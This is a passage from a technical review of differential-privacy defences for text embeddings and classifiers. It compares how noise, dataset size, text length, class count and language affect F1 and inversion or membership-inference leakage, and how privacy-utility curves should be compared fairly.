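At λ = 0.01, ME5 lost 6.5% of its English score and GTR lost 1.7%. On cross-lingual search, they lost 11.9% and 4.7% respectively. ME5's embeddings seem to be more tightly packed, as in language B. The inversion attack's first guesses at English texts were equally rough for both models, but the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the guesses and the originals was 0.97 in ME5 and 0.88 in GTR. For vectors of length 1, those cosines correspond to distances of about 0.23 and 0.49.

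The loss in score differs between encoders, but it was nearly the same for all four languages tested. At λ = 0.01, ME5's cross-lingual score, averaged by document language, fell by 0.035 for English and Spanish, 0.034 for French and 0.033 for German. French lost the largest share of its score (15%, compared with 10% for Spanish) only because it started lowest. All four languages have plenty of training text, so we can infer little from these results about languages with less, such as Swahili or Urdu.

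Search is also much more sensitive to noise than sentiment classification. It breaks down completely at λ = 0.1, where the film-review classifiers in Chen and colleagues' ALGEN study still averaged an F1 of about 70. A search engine has to rank one document above many similar ones, and noise easily reverses the small differences between them.

Chen, Lent and Bjerva conclude that noise mainly protects monolingual encoders. At λ = 0.01, the inversion attack's BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for matching word sequences, fell from 61.6 to 9.9 on the monolingual encoder GTR. On the multilingual encoder ME5, it fell only from 49.1 to 34.1 when they trained the attack on the same kind of data. If this were a real difference in leakage, a multilingual encoder would need more noise for the same protection, and F1 would fall further.

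More likely, their attack on GTR was fragile. They also tried overwriting the first coordinate of each embedding with a language identifier, which cut GTR's BLEU to 4.7 and left search quality unchanged. Changing one of 768 coordinates can hardly remove the text, and an attacker who noticed the change could retrain on altered embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trained an attack on noisy GTR embeddings. With training noise of 0.01, BLEU stayed above 43 (on the same 0 to 100 scale) for test noise between 0.005 and 0.018, so the text was still largely recoverable at the noise level that had seemed to protect GTR.

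### How the tokeniser splits words

A tokeniser splits text into the pieces that an encoder takes as input. Common English words usually stay whole, while words in a language with less training text often break into several pieces. The likely effect of this splitting on F1 depends on where the defence adds noise.

If the noise is added to a finished sentence embedding, the amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so splitting words into more tokens can matter only by making the embedding itself worse. DP-Forward can add noise earlier, to a matrix with one row per token and a fixed overall norm. If splitting doubles the number of tokens, the norm of each row falls by about 30% while the noise on it stays the same. A classifier that relies on one or two key words should then lose more accuracy, but one that averages evidence from every token may lose no more than before.

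Token limits complicate comparisons between languages. Chen, Lent and Bjerva's French, German and Spanish texts are translations from English. With texts cut off at 64 tokens, the average length was 38 tokens in English, 50 in German, 52 in French and 63 in Spanish. With a limit of 32 tokens, a Spanish excerpt probably contains fewer words than an English one, which makes it easier to reconstruct. This may explain why their attack on ME5 reached a BLEU of 80.0 in Spanish and only 48.5 in English, a result they call unexpected. The same limit could remove useful words from a Spanish review and lower a classifier's F1 before any defence is applied.

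### Whether the grammar reveals the author's gender

French regularly marks the writer's own gender in sentences like "I am disappointed", but German and Danish do not. A French customer writes "je suis déçue" if she is a woman and "je suis déçu" if he is a man, while the German "ich bin enttäuscht" and the Danish "jeg er skuffet" are the same for both. Plant and colleagues point to gendered grammar in both French and German. German does have gendered nouns, such as "Kundin" for a female customer, but a reviewer can easily avoid them.

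Gender marking could change how much random noise the owner needs, though it shouldn't change how a given amount affects the rating classifier. If gender marking doubles the distance between the average embeddings of men's and women's reviews, the owner needs roughly twice as much noise to hold the attacker to the same accuracy, provided the noise is large compared with the spread within each group. In language A, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers F1 by a further seven points. With gradient reversal, the drop in F1 should depend on whether the features that reveal gender also help predict the rating.

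The Trustpilot comparison can't test this, because the attackers' scores have different floors in different languages and the datasets differ in many other ways. *The Model's Language Matters* measures how many forms a word takes in general, not how often the grammar reveals gender. It used one encoder per language to sort medical texts into nine groups by length.

A membership-inference attack on these classifiers was correct 59% of the time in English, 51% to 54% in Spanish and Italian, and 50% in French. The study attributes the lower leakage in French and Spanish to richer word forms. But by its own measure, French has 1.35 forms per dictionary word, Spanish 1.23, English 1.22 and Italian 1.16, so word forms can't explain the difference in leakage between Spanish and English.

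The ranking also changes with the attack. Given five-word prompts, the English text generator reproduced fewer than 1,000 distinct passages from its training data, compared with about 1,200 for French, over 6,000 for Spanish and over 8,000 for Italian. With six language measures and only four languages, at least one measure is likely to match almost any ranking.

### Low reconstruction scores in other languages

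*LAGO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a large difference between languages in how embeddings respond to noise. The attack extends ALGEN by learning the linear maps for several languages together and keeping the maps for similar languages close to each other. A decoder trained on English then turns the mapped embeddings into text.

Yu and colleagues tested two versions of the attack against LapMech and PurMech at ε = 1, 4, 8 and 12, with 100 leaked text-embedding pairs. The table gives the range of Rouge-L over all 16 combinations, and the average cosine similarity between mapped embeddings and their targets at ε = 12.

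| Language of the texts | Rouge-L | Cosine at ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 12.6–14.1 | 0.08 |
| French | 1.2–2.5 | 0.09 |
| German | 0.3–1.2 | 0.11 |
| Spanish | 1.3–2.3 | 0.11 |

A lower chance-level score is a better explanation than their conclusion that attacks across languages are highly sensitive to noise. The decoder tends to write English whatever it receives, which earns some points by chance on English texts but almost none on German ones. Chen and colleagues found that, even without noise, an attack across languages often produces text in the wrong language, which makes Rouge-L misleading. A correct English translation of a German sentence can score close to zero even though it reveals everything the sentence says.

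The English scores also don't change consistently between ε = 1 and ε = 12, and they are close to the 12.4 that random embeddings gave in the ALGEN study on the same kind of sentences. The noise had probably stopped the attack in English too. Cosine similarity compares embeddings instead of words, so it doesn't penalise output in the wrong language. By that measure, the other three languages did no worse than English.

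*LAGO* doesn't report how much the noise lowers F1 in any of these languages. Instead, it cites the ALGEN study's English results on SNLI, where accuracy was about 40% at ε = 1 and 60% at ε = 12. Those results come from the runs whose scores are too high for the stated noise.

### Languages outside Western Europe

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how embedding noise affects a classifier in a non-European or low-resource language. XNLI would suit such a test because it has the same sentences and labels in 15 languages, including Swahili, Urdu and Thai. Researchers could embed all the sentences with one encoder, add the same noise and compare the drop in performance across languages.

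Studies of leakage already cover more languages. *Against All Odds* (Chen, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) ran inversion attacks in 20 languages written in 12 scripts. Languages written in Arabic and Cyrillic scripts were particularly vulnerable, as were Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi and Urdu. If the same holds for noisy embeddings, protecting those languages equally well would take more noise, which would probably lower F1 further.

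A failed attack is weaker evidence that a language is safe. Chen, Lent and Bjerva also tried inversion in Finnish and Hungarian, with a different encoder, and BLEU never rose above 8. In Finnish, the first stage of the attack scored 7.7, but the second stage, which should have improved the guesses, mostly returned empty text. This suggests that the attack was faulty rather than that Finnish protects its speakers.

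## Why does the same defence cost more on some datasets?

Much of the difference comes from the number and length of the training texts, the number of classes, and how much the labels depend on exact wording. A large training set helps a classifier learn despite noise, but it can't remove the noise from new texts that the classifier has to label. In a 2025 study with up to a million texts, more data usually reduced the loss of F1 without eliminating it, and often made the texts' authors much easier to identify.

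### Number of training texts

A simple classifier averages the embeddings in each class and assigns a new text to the class with the nearest average. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on every coordinate. If each customer adds noise to their own embedding, the noise in an average of n embeddings has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If a trusted curator instead totals the clean embeddings and adds noise once, the standard deviation in the average is 1/n. Averaging doesn't reduce noise on the new text's embedding.

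| Training texts per class | Noise in the average, added by each customer | Noise in the average, added once by a curator | Noise on a new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

Wagner (2025), in *Learning from End User Data with Shuffled Differential Privacy over Kernel Densities*, tested this kind of classifier on three English datasets with 67,300 to 560,000 training texts. With a trusted curator, accuracy was close to the undefended level even at small ε. The test embeddings had no noise, so these results don't cover protecting a customer who sends in a new review.

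The classifier needs far more data when no trusted curator holds the raw records. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) proves that, for ε below 1, local differential privacy reduces the effective number of records from n to at most about ε²n, and in many problems with d numbers per record to about ε²n/d. In those problems, 100,000 embeddings of 768 numbers at ε = 0.5 are equivalent to roughly 33 clean ones, ignoring constant factors. Matching 1,000 clean embeddings would take about three million.

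The loss doesn't always shrink steadily as data grows. In *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference*, Abouelenein and Torki (2026) grouped similar training embeddings into buckets, counted the texts of each class in each bucket, and added Laplace noise to the counts. A new text gets the class with the most votes in its buckets. The table gives accuracy on TREC, a set of questions in six classes.

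| Training questions | 100 | 400 | 800 | 5,452 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 79.2 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 94.4 |
| Private | 71.4 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 90.0 |
| Loss | 7.8 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 4.4 |

In Abouelenein and Torki's results, increasing the training set from 100 to 400 questions improved the undefended classifier a lot but barely improved the private one, so the gap between them more than doubled. The gap then began to shrink, but the private classifier caught up only with thousands of examples. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that more data consistently reduces the gap.

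### Rewriting up to a million texts

Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *With Privacy, Size Matters*, varied dataset size directly, using between a tenth and all of each of five English datasets. They rewrote the texts with 1-Diffractor (ε = 0.5, 1 or 3 per word), DP-Prompt (a stated ε of 1.14, 1.33 or 1.6 per token) and DP-BART (ε = 500, 1,000 or 1,500 per text). At each size, they trained DeBERTa-v3 on 90% of the rewritten texts and tested it on the rest.

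The table gives the points of micro F1 lost at ε = 0.5, 1.14 and 1,000, in that order. The task in AG News is to sort texts into four news topics, in MNLI to identify how two texts relate, and in the other datasets to classify sentiment. DP-BART was so slow that it ran on only 100,000 of the tweets.

| Dataset | Texts | 1-Diffractor: a tenth | All | DP-Prompt: a tenth | All | DP-BART: a tenth | All |
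|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 120,000 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11.3 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Trustpilot | 366,210 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Yelp | 22,043 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 12.3 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| Tweets | about 1,000,000 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 41.4 | 47.3 | 8.6 | 37.0 |

The F1 loss narrowed in 10 of the 15 comparisons. But at these settings, training on rewritten texts never gave a higher F1 than training on a tenth as many original texts, and matched it only once (DP-Prompt on AG News).

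On the tweets, every loss in F1 grew with more training data. More data can't help if the rewritten text no longer contains the information needed to classify it. In the DP-BART comparison, the undefended classifier's F1 rose from 59.5 to 90.6 as the data grew, while that of the classifier trained on rewritten tweets rose only from 50.9 to 53.6. With DP-Prompt, F1 was 50.0 even with all million tweets, about what a classifier gets by always answering "positive".

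The same DP-Prompt setting lowered the score by only 2.2 points on AG News. This is odd because DP-Prompt should produce almost random text at its stated ε, which fits the result on the tweets but not the one on the news. The noise may have differed between the two datasets. The tweets' labels also come from VADER, which scores sentiment from a word list, so a faithful paraphrase without the listed words may no longer match its label.

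Trustpilot's losses look small partly because 93% of the reviews are positive, so a classifier that always predicts "positive" already scores well. On the full dataset, the undefended classifier scored only 6.6 points above that floor, and 1-Diffractor removed 3.6 of those points.

### More data also helps the attacker

Meisenbacher and Matthes also trained attackers on the rewritten texts. The table gives the attackers' micro F1 at the same three settings.

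| Method | Yelp author: a tenth | All | Tweet author: a tenth | All | Trustpilot gender: a tenth | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8.1 | 63.5 | 2.8 | 45.8 | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| 1-Diffractor | 5.0 | 29.3 | 2.3 | 36.0 | 64.5 | 63.5 |
| DP-Prompt | 3.5 | 19.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 69.4 |
| DP-BART | 5.7 | 17.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 |

An attacker needs many examples to learn a person's style, and a tenth of the Yelp set has only about 44 reviews for each of its 50 authors. Gender has two classes with thousands of examples each, so the attacker had little left to learn from more data. A defence that seems to hide authors in a small sample may therefore fail once an attacker has ten times as much text.

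Meisenbacher and Matthes argue that larger datasets generally improve the trade-off between privacy and utility. A regression supports this, but its outcome is their "relative gain" score, which for tweets doesn't subtract the floor, meaning the F1 of a classifier that has learned nothing. On tweets, DP-Prompt gets a relative gain of 0.51 with a classifier that learned nothing, which is higher than the 0.10 to 0.36 that 1-Diffractor gets with a classifier that still works.

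They also argue that a rewritten text is harder to match to its original in a larger pool of texts. On Trustpilot with 1-Diffractor at ε = 0.5, the original's average rank among the nearest neighbours went from 204th to 641st as the pool grew. The same test probably went wrong on the tweets. Even with 1-Diffractor's weakest noise, the average ranks there, from about 5,000 to 9,500, are almost exactly what random matching would give in pools of 10,000 to 100,000 tweets.

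### Text length

Text length can increase or reduce the F1 loss, depending on whether the privacy budget applies to each word or to the whole text. If ε is fixed per word, the total budget grows with the text, so a 200-word review at ε = 1 has a total budget of 200. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* adds that word-by-word methods give no privacy guarantee between texts of different lengths, because the output reveals the word count.

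When each text has a fixed privacy budget (ε), longer texts get more noise on each word. In one setting of an experiment in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025), a dataset averaging 209 words per text has a budget of 208 per text. A 50-word text gets an ε of about 4.2 per word, and a 400-word text gets 0.52.

Suppose each word's vector carries a little evidence about the label, and the classifier adds it up. A text four times as long then has four times the evidence. With a fixed ε per word, the total noise only doubles, so the classifier does better. With a fixed ε per text, the noise on each word also quadruples, so the total noise grows eightfold and the ratio of evidence to noise halves. Noise added to a finished sentence embedding is the same size for any text length, so neither effect applies.

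### Number of classes

With more classes, noise is more likely to push a wrong class's score above the correct one's. Suppose every class's score has normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation, and the correct class leads each of the others by two standard deviations before the noise is added. The classifier is then right about 92% of the time with two classes, 82% with four and 62% with 14. Datasets with more classes also usually have fewer training texts per class and smaller distances between classes.

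Abouelenein and Torki's results broadly follow this pattern. These datasets have between 5,452 and 8,662 training texts, and the scores are accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 2 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 85.2 |
| AG News | 4 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 79.3 |
| TREC | 6 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 53.2 |
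| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 64.5 |

TREC lost more than DBpedia despite having fewer classes, probably because its training set is smaller and its classes are uneven. SUBJ lost six points even at ε = 8 and only two more at ε = 0.1, so most of its loss probably comes from sorting texts into buckets, not from the noise.

F1 falls most for rare classes. In *One size does not fit all*, Senge, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2021) trained BERT with DP-SGD at ε = 1 to label parts of speech. On one dataset, F1 was 0.66 for nouns, which had 17,873 training examples, and 0.00 for adverbs, which had 4,180. In a name-recognition task, a smaller network reached an accuracy of 0.81 by labelling almost every word "not a name", but its macro F1 was 0.20.

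### Keywords and exact wording

A label is much easier to predict after a privacy defence if any one of several words can reveal it than if all of them are needed. If four words matter and each independently has an even chance of surviving the defence, 94% of texts keep at least one of them, but only 6% keep all four. A negative film review often contains several negative words, whereas whether one sentence contradicts another can depend on a single "not" or a date.

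This fits the finding that Gaussian noise caused a larger loss on SNLI than on SST-2, and the loss of grammar judgements under word replacement. It also fits DP-BART's results at ε = 1,000, where scores fell by 16.5 points on MNLI and 10.4 on AG News, even though MNLI has three times as many texts and Meisenbacher and Matthes rewrote only one text in each MNLI pair.

An easy way to test whether a classifier relies on word order is to shuffle the words in a dataset's test texts. If its predictions stay the same, word order matters little to it. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found in *Out of Order* that 75% to 90% of the correct predictions by BERT-based classifiers on many GLUE tasks were unchanged after shuffling. Deleting random words is a better test of whether a classifier relies on one word or on many.

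The wording of a dataset's texts is a poor predictor of how much DP-SGD lowers performance. When Senge and colleagues trained nearly all of BERT at ε = 1, it classified 77% of SNLI pairs correctly but gave almost every film review the same label. When they trained only the last two layers, accuracy on SNLI was 35%, close to chance, while macro F1 on the reviews was above 0.7. The larger set of weights may have learned despite the noise on SNLI because that dataset has 570,000 pairs, compared with 50,000 reviews.

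### Which network suits which dataset under DP-SGD?

*On the Privacy–Utility Trade-Off in Differentially Private Hierarchical Text Classification* (Wunderlich, Bernau and colleagues, 2022) compares three networks on classes arranged in a tree, such as product categories and subcategories. The first averages word vectors, the second is a convolutional network that detects short word patterns, and the third is BERT, a transformer. Each was trained with DP-Adam, a variant of DP-SGD, which adds the noise during training.

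| Dataset | Texts | Average words | Classes at the three levels used | Best accuracy once the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestBuy products | 51,646 | 34 | 19, 164, 612 | Convolutional network |
| DBPedia articles | 337,739 | 102 | 9, 70, 219 | Transformer |
| Reuters news | about 804,000 | 237 | 4, 55, 43 | Transformer |

The last column compares the networks at the point where a membership-inference attack does no better than guessing. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend transformers for large datasets of long texts and convolutional networks for small datasets of short ones. With only three datasets, they can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of text length, and BestBuy also has the most classes.

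The convolutional network's advantage on BestBuy also depends on that attack. The attack failed against this network even at ε = 33,731, which is too large to guarantee any privacy, but it failed against the other two networks only when ε was lowered to about 1 to 1.5. At similar values of ε, the word-averaging network generally lost the least accuracy on all three datasets.

Small datasets can need more protection as well as being harmed more by noise. Without a defence, the attack on BERT was right 75% of the time with 400 BestBuy training texts, 65% with 4,000 and 53% with 41,625. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. More detailed labels also led to slightly more leakage. Against the word-averaging network, the attack was right 51% of the time with one level of categories and 57% with seven.

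### Predicting the cost on a new dataset

A company can rule out some settings before testing. If it needs 80% accuracy on two equally common classes, local differential privacy at ε = 1 won't work, because accuracy can't exceed 73.1%. The class counts give the floor and show which classes are too rare to learn under noise. The text lengths show how much privacy budget each word would get. For Gaussian noise on stored embeddings, the distance between two class averages and the spread within each class give a rough estimate of accuracy. The classifier is likely to confuse the closest pair of classes first.

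These checks can't show how well a retrained classifier will adapt or how much text an attacker will recover. Measuring either requires a trial that adds noise at the same point as the real system, at several strengths. Repeating the trial with a quarter, half and all of the data shows whether F1 is still rising or stays near its floor. The attacker in the trial should have as much text as a real one could collect, because the Yelp attack looked harmless with a tenth of the reviews.

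A two-point drop is also easy to miss with a small test set. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.5 points with 200 test texts and 0.5 with 5,000.

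## How should two privacy-utility curves be compared?

Two defences should be compared at the same measured leakage, under the same attack, to see which leaves the higher F1. Matching them by ε or by noise strength can reverse the result. The procedure has six steps:

1. Check that both defences act at the same stage, such as the training texts, the stored embeddings or the review that a customer sends in later.
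2. Check that both F1 scores are the same variant.
3. Check that both defences faced the same attack, with the same access and data, and that the same score measured its success.
4. Mark the floor on each axis.
5. Read off both F1 scores at the same measured leakage.
6. See whether one curve lies above the other throughout or the two cross.

### Checks before plotting

Published figures often fail the first three checks. In *Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected the utility losses that papers reported for their own defences for images, text and graphs. They declined to rank the defences because the attacks, datasets and privacy measures all differed.

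Studies that share a mechanism, dataset and classifier can still apply the mechanism at different stages. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) trained DeBERTa-v3 on privately rewritten Trustpilot reviews and tested it on the original ones. Meisenbacher and Matthes tested theirs on rewritten reviews. Both studies included DP-BART and DP-Prompt, but their F1 scores don't belong on the same plot because only the second study's scores reflect the damage that rewriting does to the review being classified.

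Mixing F1 variants can produce a large gap between classifiers that behave identically. In two studies by Meisenbacher and colleagues, a classifier that labels every Yelp review positive scores a macro F1 of 48.1 in one and a micro F1 of 93.5 in the other.

The choice of attack score matters just as much. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* compares two attacks on noisy embeddings from the encoder GTE. The first produced texts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the originals, but its BLEU score was only 1.0, so it recovered almost none of the original wording. The second had a lower cosine similarity, 0.86, but a BLEU score of 31.5. The first attack therefore looks more dangerous by cosine similarity but less dangerous by BLEU.

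### Correcting for the floors

Two ratios put different tasks on a common scale:

retained utility = (F1 − floor) / (undefended F1 − floor)

remaining leakage = (attack score − floor) / (undefended attack score − floor)

Each measure equals 100% without a defence and 0% at the floor. The table shows them for Chen and colleagues' results on T5 embeddings with Gaussian noise of strength λ. The F1 floor is chance, which is 50 for the two classes of SST-2 and 33.3 for the three classes of SNLI. The leakage floor is the attack's Rouge-L on random embeddings, which is 6.57 for SST-2 and 12.42 for SNLI.

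| λ | SST-2: retained utility | SST-2: remaining leakage | SNLI: retained utility | SNLI: remaining leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 84% | 119% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 30% | 85% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 16% | 48% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 2% | 16% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 3% | −9% | 2% |

At λ = 0.1, the same noise removes a larger share of the useful information on SNLI than on SST-2, and a smaller share of the private information. On SST-2, F1 falls from 89.5 to 79, so the classifier keeps 29 of its 39.5 points above chance, or 73%. The attack's Rouge-L falls from 25.06 to 9.57, which leaves 3.00 of its 18.49 points above the floor, or 16%. On SNLI, F1 falls from 62.9 to 47.6, which leaves 48% of the points above chance, and Rouge-L falls from 42.89 to 19.32, which leaves 23% of the points above the floor.

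F1 fell by 10.5 points on SST-2 and by 15.3 on SNLI. Because SNLI had fewer points above chance to lose, these raw drops greatly understate the gap between the two datasets in the share of above-chance F1 lost.

Retained utility depends on the choice of floor. Chen and colleagues' classifiers scored 56.02 on SST-2 and 40.33 on SNLI with random embeddings. With those scores as floors, retained utility at λ = 0.1 is 69% on SST-2 and 32% on SNLI. Chance is probably the better floor here, because the random-embedding scores were probably high by luck. At λ = 1, where hardly any information should survive, the average F1 over the five encoders is 50.4 on SST-2 and 31.8 on SNLI.

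No simple formula gives the floor for Rouge-L, so random embeddings are the natural way to measure it. The scores at λ = 1, which average 6.5 on SST-2 and 13.0 on SNLI, support the measured values.

Retained utility is useful for comparing tasks, but not for choosing between encoders, because a poor classifier can keep 95% of its lead over chance and still have a lower F1 than a good one that keeps 80%. When the task is the same, raw F1 is the better vertical axis. Retained utility is also unstable when the undefended classifier barely beats chance. On the Yelp reviews, for example, a one-point change in F1 can move it by more than half.

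### How much of a difference is chance?

A retained utility of 119% would mean that noise improved the classifier. On SNLI, light noise of λ = 0.01 raised F1 with T5 from 62.9 to 68.6. But the test set has only 200 items, and the 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n items is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.63 and n = 200, the 95% confidence interval is 63% plus or minus about 7 points. The apparent gain is only 6 points, or 12 more correct answers (138 instead of 126), so it is not evidence that noise helps.

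A paired test is more sensitive, since both classifiers labelled the same 200 items. It uses only the items that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. A net gain of 12 would be significant at the usual 5% level if there were no more than about 37 such items. Chen and colleagues report only totals, so nobody else can run this test on their results.

The neighbouring scores also suggest chance variation. With T5, F1 fell from 66.4 at λ = 0.001 to 62.6 at λ = 0.005, then rose to 68.6 at λ = 0.01. With ADA-2, the same noise of λ = 0.01 lowered F1 from 74.8 to 66.9.

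Taking the ratio of two scores magnifies their errors. If the errors in the undefended and defended scores are independent, the 95% interval is about ±16 points for the 73% on SST-2 and about ±26 for the 48% on SNLI. The true intervals are probably narrower because the scores share test items, but the T5 results alone can't show that the two tasks differ. The stronger evidence is that all five encoders kept a larger share on SST-2 than on SNLI.

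Leakage scores have errors too. On SST-2 at λ = 1, Rouge-L ranged from 5.9 to 7.1 across the encoders, although almost nothing was left to recover. When leakage scores are this low, a difference of less than one point between two defences means very little.

### Reading the curves at equal leakage

Matching on leakage changes the comparison between LapMech and SPARSE, the defence that concentrates noise where embeddings reveal private words. At ε = 5 on the sentence-similarity task STS12, SPARSE scored 34.1 and leaked 4.3% of private words, while LapMech scored 29.3 and leaked 7.4%. Interpolating linearly between SPARSE's two nearest points gives it a score of about 40 at 7.4% leakage. Its lead is therefore about 11 points at equal leakage, compared with about 5 at equal ε.

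The same calculation at LapMech's other settings puts SPARSE ahead by about 6 points at 22% leakage, 1 point at 38% and almost nothing at 49%. SPARSE's curve is above or level with LapMech's throughout, so on this task and against this attack it is the better choice whatever leakage the owner accepts. These are similarity scores, but F1 curves can be compared in the same way.

On the film reviews, the curves for T5 and ADA-2 cross. At λ = 0.05, T5 has a higher F1 than ADA-2 (87.5 compared with 82.5), but the attack also recovers more from T5 (a Rouge-L of 12.11 compared with 9.39). Raising λ to 0.1 brings T5's Rouge-L down to 9.57, close to ADA-2's, but lowers its F1 to 79.0, so ADA-2 is ahead at that level of privacy. At a Rouge-L of 12.11, T5 is ahead, because ADA-2's interpolated F1 is about 85. All these gaps are small enough to be chance, so the two are best treated as tied.

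When two curves cross by more than chance would explain, the owner has to decide how much leakage is acceptable and compare F1 at that level. An average over the whole curve can mislead because it includes settings nobody would use, such as noise so strong that the classifier only guesses.

A straight line between two measured points only approximates the curve. F1 often drops steeply over a narrow range of noise, so a fair comparison needs several settings near the leakage level of interest. Two curves can be compared only within the range that both cover.

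### Why equal ε doesn't mean equal privacy

Under metric differential privacy, the bound depends on ε multiplied by a distance, so ε has different units in mechanisms that measure distance differently. Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan (2021) ran into this problem with *BRR*, a word-replacement mechanism for phones. BRR turns each word's vector into 256 bits, flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), and outputs the word whose bits are closest to the result. It measures distance by the number of bits that differ, while the mechanism they wanted to compare it with, from Feyisetan and colleagues, uses straight-line distance.

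Carvalho and colleagues matched the two distance measures by their privacy-loss bounds. They calculated a typical distance P between words under each measure, then chose a value of ε for each so that ε × P was the same for both.

Suppose the average distance between words is 8 in a straight line and 128 in bits. At ε = 12, the original mechanism has a bound of 12 × 8 = 96. BRR reaches the same bound at ε = 0.75, where it keeps each bit with a probability of 68%. If we instead match the mechanisms by the largest distance, say 20 in a straight line and 200 in bits, BRR's matching ε rises to 1.2 and it keeps each bit with a probability of 77%. Changing only the distance used for matching therefore makes BRR add less noise, so it should classify better.

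Carvalho and colleagues used the average distance between words and report that the maximum would have significantly favoured BRR. The maximum gives a true bound for every pair of words, but a few outlying words can determine it. The average avoids this, but the matched figure then overstates the protection for the many pairs that are further apart than average.

With the average, the two mechanisms gave similar accuracy on film reviews when the original mechanism's ε was below 5, and BRR was more accurate above that. A membership-inference attack did no better than chance against either mechanism below ε = 12. Above 12, BRR was still more accurate, but the attack succeeded more often against it, even though the two mechanisms had equal privacy bounds.

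The number of dimensions matters even when the distance is the same. At ε = 10, both attackers and classifiers can tell embeddings noised by LapMech apart much more easily in 16 dimensions than in 768. So some of the accuracy gained by reducing the dimensions probably comes from weaker protection.

The unit of protection can also differ, since ε applies to each token in some mechanisms and to the whole text in others. Li and colleagues note that adding up the per-token ε values gives a valid but loose bound for the whole text, so the total may greatly overstate the privacy loss.

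Gaussian noise also requires a choice of δ, an allowance included in its guarantee. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that someone reporting a guarantee can pick δ to make ε look smaller. For example, the same noise gives ε = 4.4 at δ = 0.00001 and ε = 3.1 at δ = 0.001.

Agreeing on δ doesn't fully solve this. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) shows that two mechanisms with the same ε and δ can still give substantially different protection. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends describing DP-SGD by the Gaussian noise with the closest equivalent guarantee. This description captures more of the guarantee but is less accurate for Laplace noise.

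### Using an attack as the common scale

Empirical calibration measures privacy by the success of a real attack instead of by ε. It works only if the attack weakens gradually as noise increases. Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, tested several attacks on classifiers trained with DP-SGD. The table shows results for three attacks on BERT trained on SST-2. Membership inference is scored by AUC, where 50 is no better than guessing. Decepticons and LAMP, which try to reconstruct training texts from the gradients shared during training, are scored by Rouge-L.

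| ε | Membership inference | Decepticons | LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 50.3 | 75.0 | 65.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 49.6 | 0.6 | 45.8 |
| 100,000 | 49.5 | 0.2 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 49.4 | 0.2 | 26.8 |
| 1,000 | 49.4 | 0.2 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 49.4 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 49.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Membership inference can't rank the settings, because it fails even without a privacy defence. Decepticons works well on undefended gradients but fails with even a little noise, so every setting looks equally safe. Only LAMP distinguishes between the settings, and it works only on BERT.

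Faustini and colleagues then used the reconstruction attacks to compare ordinary Gaussian noise with directional noise, which changes the angle of a gradient. Against Decepticons, directional noise gave BERT the better trade-off on two datasets of short texts, while Gaussian noise was better on long film reviews. Against LAMP, neither was clearly better on the short texts. Neither type of noise was better overall, and a study with only one dataset and one attack could have favoured either.

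Two reconstructions with the same Rouge-L score can also leak different amounts of information. LAMP reconstructed "who has seen my snorkel?" as "whokel scene has mynorkel?", which a reader can easily decode. This reconstruction scored 22.2, the same as a jumble of words from a different sentence, because Rouge-L doesn't count "mynorkel" as a match for "snorkel".

Li and colleagues built a scale for mechanisms that rewrite text. An attacker sees a rewritten text and two possible originals, and guesses which one it came from. If the attacker is right with probability p, ε must be at least ln(p/(1 − p)). A success rate of 73.1%, for example, rules out any ε below 1. To allow for chance, Li and colleagues use the lower end of a confidence interval for p. With 10,000 trials, even a perfect attacker can only prove that ε is at least about 7.5.

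They applied the test to six mechanisms on four datasets. ADePT and DP-BART, which add noise to a representation of the whole sentence, had a measured ε close to zero even when the stated ε was 1,000 or more. The measured ε of the other four was much higher. Three of them state ε per token, and the fourth, DP-ST, states it for each short statement taken from the text. The measured values predicted the other results better than the stated values did. ADePT and DP-BART greatly reduced F1 on the classification tasks, while the token-level methods preserved more of it but hid the author's gender less well.

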